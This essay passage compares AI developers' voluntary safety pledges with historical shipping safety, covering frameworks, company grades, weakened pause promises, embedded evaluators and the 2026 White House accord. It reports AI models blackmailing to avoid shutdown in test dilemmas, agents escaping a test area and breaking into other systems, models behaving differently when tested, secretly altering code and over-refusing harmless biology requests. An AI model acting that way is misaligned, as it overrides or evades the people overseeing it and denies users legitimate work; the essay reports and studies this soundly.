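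It is much harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other ten. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the companies had partly promised to do what they were doing anyway. The scoring was also lenient, because a company could earn a point for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the same goal.

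### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

In May 2024 twenty companies made more demanding promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

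*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by late 2025. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also counted at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks, more than half of them from 2025. The Paris deadline probably hurried some companies, as the public deadline hurried carmakers that had promised automatic brakes.

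*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues thought this might be natural in such a young field. A more serious fault was that many of the commitments, unlike the carmakers' braking pledge, were too vague for them to predict what a company would decide or to check later whether it had kept its word.

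### Nine companies graded

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. These are some of the results:

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Plans for controlling far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
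| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The five leading American developers had all published safety frameworks. The three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had not, and the Institute was still urging the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

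The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because a C+ depends on what the graders expect. The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the seven experts runs a group that lobbies for regulation. The experts also set their own weights for the indicators. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition and only Meta's rose, but the Institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, so the two editions are not strictly comparable.

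A published framework may also have little influence on what a company does. The reviewers found nothing at xAI that tied a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's safety advisory group.

### Promises to pause

The most expensive promise a developer can make is to stop work on a model while its competitors carry on. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

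In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Google DeepMind similarly argues that its framework's strongest precautions would protect society only if every relevant developer took them, so the framework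 presents them as recommendations for the whole industry.

These explanations closely match the race model, in which a careful leader becomes less careful when a rival gets close. The reasoning may be sound, but it also suits companies that want to keep going. Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made its promise, but the promise was easier to make then because no model was close to the limits.

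The same companies have meanwhile added to their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company before release. Anthropic has committed to third-party audits, and Meta gives more detail on how it identifies threats. The frameworks now provide more information about risk but commit the companies to less if the risk turns out to be high.

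In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every version depended on several well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that all could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. A joint pause is a reasonable answer to a race, but the companies have so far given up nothing by proposing one.

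### A model held back for two months

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best recent example of a company giving up sales for safety. By the Future of Life Institute's account, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write a working attack for less than $50. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure their software first.

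Companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, so some suspicion of the announcement was natural. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

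The restriction presumably cost Anthropic revenue, though outsiders don't know how much. It also benefited the company. If the model had been on general sale and had helped criminals shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps new legislation. And if the trend is a fair guide to where competitors stood, Anthropic could wait a while without losing its lead. The race model predicts that a developer will be careful in that position.

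On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The episode is evidence that a developer will delay a release for about two months while it builds safeguards. It is much less clear whether a developer would withhold a model for years if a rival were about to release an equal one.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could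 slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report does not establish how many employees held these views. Anthropic's reply is fair but incomplete, since several of the year's accidents began in testing rather than after a release. That also means withholding the next model from customers, as Anthropic did with a model in April, may not be enough.

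### Evaluators inside the building

Until 2026 independent researchers mostly tested models from the outside, for a limited time. In October, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

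OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

In both cases the company chose its evaluators and set the terms, and it could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued more broadly, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as agreed standards of measurement, a way to report failures outside the company, and a duty to fix them. Otherwise, she said, an evaluation may become "a checkbox exercise".

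When OpenAI made its announcement, it was already backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work within their development process. OpenAI's support resembles Alcoa's support for climate legislation. Rubio-Licht also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators across the industry, and that Elon Musk wanted developers to test one another's models.

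### "Morally binding"

The pledges of late 2026 followed a summer of AI security incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a testing area and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported an incident. In a September poll, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious damage.

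On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control that each developer is supposed to set up:

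1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

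The text is about a page long and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The companies committed to the measures even though they accepted that governments might eventually make them law.

Even some signatories described the accord as incomplete. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but its *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) judged the accord in many ways a positive step that left questions unanswered.

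Critics focused on enforcement. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risk. His argument about liability is the same one economists make about external harm.

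In early December the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

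The accord's deadlines are still an improvement on the commitments of 2023. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor and who it is. The quality of the audit will be harder to judge, because the accord leaves its scope, the auditor's access and the publication of results to be worked out. A company could therefore meet the first deadline with an undemanding auditor.

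The timing fits the theory that firms volunteer when a law looks likely but avoidable. Bills were circulating in Congress, states were passing their own laws, and an election was five weeks away. But the summer's accidents had also alarmed customers and the public, and companies might have wanted to reassure them even with no law in prospect.

The Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed in December, are much less demanding. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them. The ten principles include fairness, prudence, human dignity and protection of the environment. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stay under human control. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model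 developers*, it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are probably too general for anyone to prove a breach, so they should count for little as evidence of what the signatories will do.

### From promise to duty

Some of these measures are now legally required in the European Union, where the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their model files. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the law in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

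California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Each company decides most of what its framework contains and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California can therefore penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework but not for withdrawing one. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois law, SB 315, with these two laws. In September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards.

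Congress has been slower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The same week OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) explained in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that the blueprint would adopt the substance of recent and pending state laws. The FRONTIER Act followed in September. None of these had become law by early December. Trump opposes federal legislation, and according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse when the companies' leaders signed the accord. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have already published proposals for it.

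These laws make it hard to tell how much of the spread of safety frameworks was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Frameworks from 2023 and 2024 are reasonably good evidence of voluntary adoption, but those from 2026 are more like the double-hulled tankers that owners ordered in 1992, when they could foresee what the law would require.

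Federal pressure has further blurred the line between voluntary and required measures, without any new statute. A White House executive order in early June invited developers to share models with the government before release. CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order was unlikely to change what the industry did. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to order its suspension on national security grounds. According to Forlini (2026), writing in *Fortune*, officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the model came back. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

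The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, run in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. That may overstate how settled the arrangement is, but it is right about the secrecy. In August the White House went over a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and would not publish it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that companies usually have self-interested reasons for accepting voluntary regulation. After June 2026, one of those reasons was fear of an export order. No statute requires early government testing, but a developer that skips it takes a large commercial risk, so the practice is poor evidence of what companies do without government pressure.

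### Near universal, partial and rare

The table sorts the main measures by uptake. The last column is a judgement about what a company gains apart from avoiding accidents.

| Measure | Uptake | Likely gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Near universal** | | |
| Reporting what a model can do | 16 of 16 White House signatories (2024) | advertising |
| Joining a body that shares safety information | 16 of 16 (2024) | contacts, influence over standards |
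| Marking AI-generated images and sound | average score of 84% among the 8 signatories that make them (2024) | fewer scandals over fakes |
| **Partial** | | |
| Publishing a safety framework | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories (2025); 5 of 9 companies in the index (2026) | compliance with new laws, reputation |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 8 of 16 scored above zero (2024) | cheap security testing |
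| **Rare** | | |
| Testing for every risk on the White House list | 2 of 16 (2024) | little |
| Disclosing a programme against theft by insiders | 1 of 16 (2024) | protection of trade secrets |
| Giving outside evaluators a place inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI (late 2026) | credibility after accidents |
| Holding back a finished model because of its abilities | Anthropic, for about two months (2026) | fewer lawsuits, some publicity |
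| Promising to pause alone | four leading developers weakened or withdrew it (by mid-2026) | almost none |

The pattern roughly fits the adoption condition. The measures that every company took were cheap or doubled as marketing, and the one that would have given competitors the market did not last. Rewards for reporting flaws fit less well, because they are cheap and useful to the company, yet half of the signatories scored nothing for them. Wang and colleagues were also surprised by this, since a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Companies may be reluctant because outsiders who look for flaws also find embarrassing ones.

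Most of the figures come from the end of 2024, and several have probably improved since. More developers now share information with the government, for example, if only because of what happened to Fable 5. The ranking of the measures has probably changed less than the figures.

### Behind the published documents

Almost all of this evidence comes from what companies chose to publish, so it can make them look better or worse than they are. A developer with excellent security may score zero because it publishes nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute gave up trying to grade how well companies protect their model files because they reveal so little. Four of the nine companies did not reply to its survey. Chinese developers may look worse than they are because their regulatory system relies less on voluntary public documents, though the Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese rules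 to reduce this bias.

The opposite error, giving a company too much credit, is more worrying. The Institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its White House commitments, and in July 2026 the Institute ranked it first for assessing risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. In September the *New York Times* reported, from company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months earlier, which scoring published documents would not have revealed.

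One incident does not make the scores worthless. OpenAI may test more than its competitors and still have accidents. But the scores mostly measure whether a company has a procedure, while the emails concerned whether managers followed one when they were in a hurry. Evaluators who work inside a company have a better chance of finding out whether procedures are followed. In October 2026, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of a public risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

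## Where the comparison between ships and AI systems holds and where it fails

AI companies have so far behaved much as shipowners did, adopting the safety measures that were profitable and moving slowly on the rest. But similar behavior can have different causes, and AI models differ from ships. Developers can alter a model in weeks, while altering a hull is slow and expensive. A hull is also fairly easy to inspect, whereas nobody yet knows how to inspect a model properly.

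### What AI safeguards cost

By 1996 a double hull added 10 to 17% to the price of a new tanker and 5 to 13% to its running costs. An AI safeguard can require extra computing, make the model refuse harmless requests, or worsen its performance at unrelated tasks.

Researchers call the performance a model loses through alignment training an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured an early example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3, which had only continued a piece of text, to give answers that people rated highly. It then did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of the original kind of training text removed much of the loss. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

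Filters against dangerous requests came later and at first had greater drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a set of separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic researchers, 2026) describes a successor that added only about 1% to the computing and refused about one ordinary request in 2,000.

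Biologists face a heavier burden than those averages show. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of how models screen biological sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 6.6%. The two models refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%, a gap within the margin of error), so most of Sonnet's extra refusals seem to have added little protection. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only one sequence, a harmless one that it judged to contain invalid codes, so its screening would cause biologists almost no delay but provide no safeguard.

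The newest work on lost performance is encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, largely preserved general ability, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults had public tests, so the result is little evidence of how much performance would be lost by fixing a fault that nobody can measure.

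Delaying a release is a different kind of expense, and a growing one. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its public share offering disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If those leases ran for ten years on average, the rent would come to about $3.5 billion a month. During a delay, the machines would still run older models and experiments, but Anthropic would owe the same rent without revenue from the new product to help pay it.

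A company that delays also loses ground to its rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals have sped up as well, a one-month pause now loses as much ground as a two-month pause did the year before.

AI companies therefore have less financial reason than tanker owners to leave out a safeguard built into the product, but more financial reason to avoid one that holds back its release.

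### Ballast tanks and empty cargo space

Training a model to follow instructions resembles building a ship with a double bottom that holds ballast, because both are useful for reasons other than safety. Developers would do this training even if they thought AI harmless. The benefit is also larger than any shipowner got from a ballast tank. Ouyang's team found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

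| AI measure | What the company gets besides fewer accidents | Closest part of a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | a product people will pay for | double bottom |
| Keeping agents from damaging a customer's own files | customers who come back | double bottom |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | early warning of wasted work and break-ins | side coal bunkers |
| Blocking dangerous biology requests | little, and some researchers go elsewhere | inner side skin |
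| Protecting model files against a hostile state | little beyond what commercial secrecy already requires | inner side skin |
| Delaying a finished model | nothing, and rivals take the sales | inner side skin, in a ship that sails half empty |

The bunkers are like measures that a company needs anyway and that happen to give some protection. For example, a company that runs thousands of agents has to know what they are doing, and it can use the same logs to find both bungled and dangerous experiments.

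Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that his company has taken many costly safety measures, which correspond to the Great Eastern's side skin in this comparison. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who had listed nine reasons to doubt it. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei's examples included strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos, support for California's SB 53 and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin's reasons included the end of Anthropic's promise to pause even if other companies did not, and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company.

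Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows Anthropic closely and often criticises it, accepted that the company had lost a lot through the items on Amodei's list, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. The list contradicts the strict version of the prediction, that no company accepts a loss without a side benefit or a law requiring it. Still, nearly everything on the list loses Anthropic some customers or goodwill, whereas keeping the promise it gave up could have lost it the lead.

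### Nothing like a dry dock

A surveyor can walk through a double bottom and tap the rivets. A diver measured the *Great Eastern*'s gash, and anybody could see that the ship had stayed afloat. Even for an untested design, Wilding and Peskett could calculate how far the *Mauretania* would lean.

Nobody can do the equivalent for an AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on what the models could not yet do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently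 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR judged the model safe because its capabilities were still limited, which is like judging a ship safe because it is still in shallow water. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas a sound hull would still be sound on the next voyage.

The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from an internal version of the report and METR's staff did not yet have anything like employees' access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. A second METR team saw far more when it wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The team again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's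 early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Evaluators gained more access, but they could not always publish the evidence they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. Harland & Wolff, by contrast, could show an inquiry its plans without teaching Cunard how to build a liner. Anthropic's worry is reasonable, and withholding the details is arguably a safety measure in itself, but it means that outsiders must take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

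Unlike a hull, a model can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it too, and combines fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour because each method has gaps.

#### Training that fixes the test

The best evidence on how far safety training carries over comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then tried several kinds of extra training:

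- About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.
- A much smaller set, in which the model merely advised *people* facing ethical dilemmas, did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text.

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. Training on material similar to the test was less reliable. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

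This matters for voluntary uptake because both kinds of training produce the same good score, so a customer who sees only the score can't tell which kind a company paid for. A cheaper, less careful company therefore loses nothing. The better method was also cheaper in this case, but it may not always be.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical safety training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier learned from different documents about their intended character. This gives developers a useful tool, but it also shows that the visible part of the training does not fully determine a model's values. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for new failures in simulations and found four, including models that secretly changed code and models that helped users commit fraud. Lindsey (2026),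 in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Inspecting AI systems is also getting harder. Evaluators rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. His team is working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly. If they succeed, inspectors may be able to examine AI systems as surveyors examine ships.

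Shipbuilders could not be sure that an inner side skin would stop deep damage either, so the contrast with AI is easy to exaggerate. But their disagreement was about one kind of accident, while AI researchers disagree about what the accident would look like. Because it is harder to prove that an AI safeguard works, voluntary adoption of effective safeguards, as opposed to ones that look good, is less likely for AI than for hulls.

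### Months instead of decades

The world's tankers took more than twenty years to switch to double hulls, partly because owners wait for old ships to wear out, but AI developers replace their models several times a year. Anthropic noticed the blackmail problem in its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, and by Kutasov's account its revised training had substantially improved its models by Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

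Most customers use these models over the internet, and the models run on computers that the developer controls, so a new filter can reach all those customers on the same day. By contrast, fitting an inner skin to the *Olympic* alone took five months in the yard.

Speed should therefore lead companies to adopt safety measures sooner, but it also makes those measures easier to reverse. A company can switch off a filter as quickly as it switched it on, and it must decide again how much to test each new model. A shipowner who had paid for a double hull in 1885 did not have to make that decision again each year.

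Software safeguards can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes a gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Wilding had much the same fear about double hulls, that rust would spread unseen between the two skins, though rust took years. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the filter gap itself and lowered its assessment of its safety in that area.

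### A handful of builders

In 1880 Britain alone had more than 15,000 merchant vessels, and no owner could change the industry by himself. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Those four companies account for a large part of the frontier, whereas inspecting as large a share of the merchant fleet in 1880 would have required a great many surveyors.

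When there are only a few companies, they can more easily agree on a measure together, so that none loses customers by going first, and see whether the others keep to it. This partly explains the nuclear operators' success with INPO. The theory of voluntary pollution cuts also predicts that firms will cut more when they can act together.

One company's refusal to adopt a safety measure does more damage when the industry has few companies. If one shipowner in a thousand skipped the bulkheads, the others hardly noticed, but if one AI developer in six skips safety testing, it may take the lead, and the other five know it. Anthropic's filing reflects this. As Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will host evaluators even if its competitors don't, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

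Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the model files, which anyone can copy, run and retrain. Developers cannot recall those copies or add a filter to them later, and users who dislike a safeguard can look for a version without it. This is somewhat like the old merchant fleet, in which thousands of owners each decided for themselves. The safeguards that last are the ones built in before release. Probably the closest AI equivalent to riveted plating is keeping dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. Speakers discussed this approach at a July 2026 meeting that FAR.AI describes in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

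On balance, the small number of AI developers makes them more likely than shipping companies were to voluntarily adopt any measure that all of them can accept. Having few developers helps much less with pauses, because those also need the agreement of companies in other countries.

### Who pays, and who gets hurt

Tanker owners often put each ship in a separate company with few other assets, so the threat of a lawsuit soon stopped mattering. The leading AI developers are much richer than those companies. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic completed its public offering in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. By Mowshowitz's count, it already had $131 billion on hand before then. A claim equal to the cost of the *Exxon Valdez* clean-up would be about 2% of the $117 billion.

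A developer with that much to lose has a reason to prevent even accidents whose damages would have been several times what a shipping company was worth. Liability could therefore do more for AI safety than it did for tankers, if victims can trace the harm to a particular model. It would still fail for the worst cases, such as a pandemic, because even these companies could not pay for the damage.

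Insurers do less to encourage safety in AI than they did in shipping. Lloyd's Register surveyed ships, and according to the account Mersey heard, owners fitted more bulkheads to satisfy it. Underwriters have no comparable survey of AI models. In January 2026, American insurers began using standard clauses from Verisk, an insurance data firm, that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Insurers that exclude these risks have no reason to reward anyone for reducing them.

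AI developers have a personal reason for caution that tanker owners lacked. An owner in Athens or New York lived far from the Alaskan coast where a tanker might spill its oil. If an AI system threatened everyone, the people who built it would be among the victims, along with their families. Some of them clearly think about this. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the researcher's estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Developers compete fiercely to hire such people, so their opinions carry weight that a riveter's did not.

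Self-preservation is a limited safeguard, though, because a developer in a race may still cut corners for fear that a less careful rival will win.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Shareholders are the usual explanation for why a well-meaning company can't afford restraint. Anthropic's share structure largely removes them from the question. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out who controls what:

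- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, its vote follows the public's. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.
- **Class T** is also a single share. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board, and it never expires.
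- **Class A** is what the public can buy. However many of these shares exist, together they have at most 49.9% of the vote.
- **Class N** has no vote except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

The trust has four members and one empty seat. The members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The Class T share carries no economic rights, so it gives them no financial stake. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

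Anthropic's leaders could delay a model for a year, and the public shareholders could not vote them out for it. Few shipping companies had that freedom. A company building a second *Great Eastern* would have had to raise the money from people who remembered that the first had lost money.

Founder control leaves a company free to be careful but doesn't ensure that it will be. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls xAI, and the Future of Life Institute's experts gave those companies a D+ and an F. Founder control makes a company's safety depend on a few people's judgement. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which should weaken the influence of money on their decisions. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $21 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91, so a founder who keeps the pledge would still have around $4 billion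 in stock.

Anthropic's suppliers also have a financial interest in how fast it moves. By Zinner's account, Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the offering and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both sell Anthropic computing power or the equipment for it, and Broadcom has also offered to finance Anthropic's purchases. Neither can outvote the founders, but both would have a worse customer and a worse investment if Anthropic slowed down.

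Anthropic's filing suggests that competition constrains the company more than its shareholders do. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, as Mowshowitz reads it, also warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build better AI. Anthropic's ownership makes it somewhat more likely than an ordinary company to take costly voluntary measures, but only while the founders want them.

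### Wrecks that left survivors

Shipping law mostly changed after wrecks, from the *Titanic* to the *Prestige*. Each wreck was terrible for the people it affected, but it left survivors to testify, other ships to alter and a parliament to pass the law.

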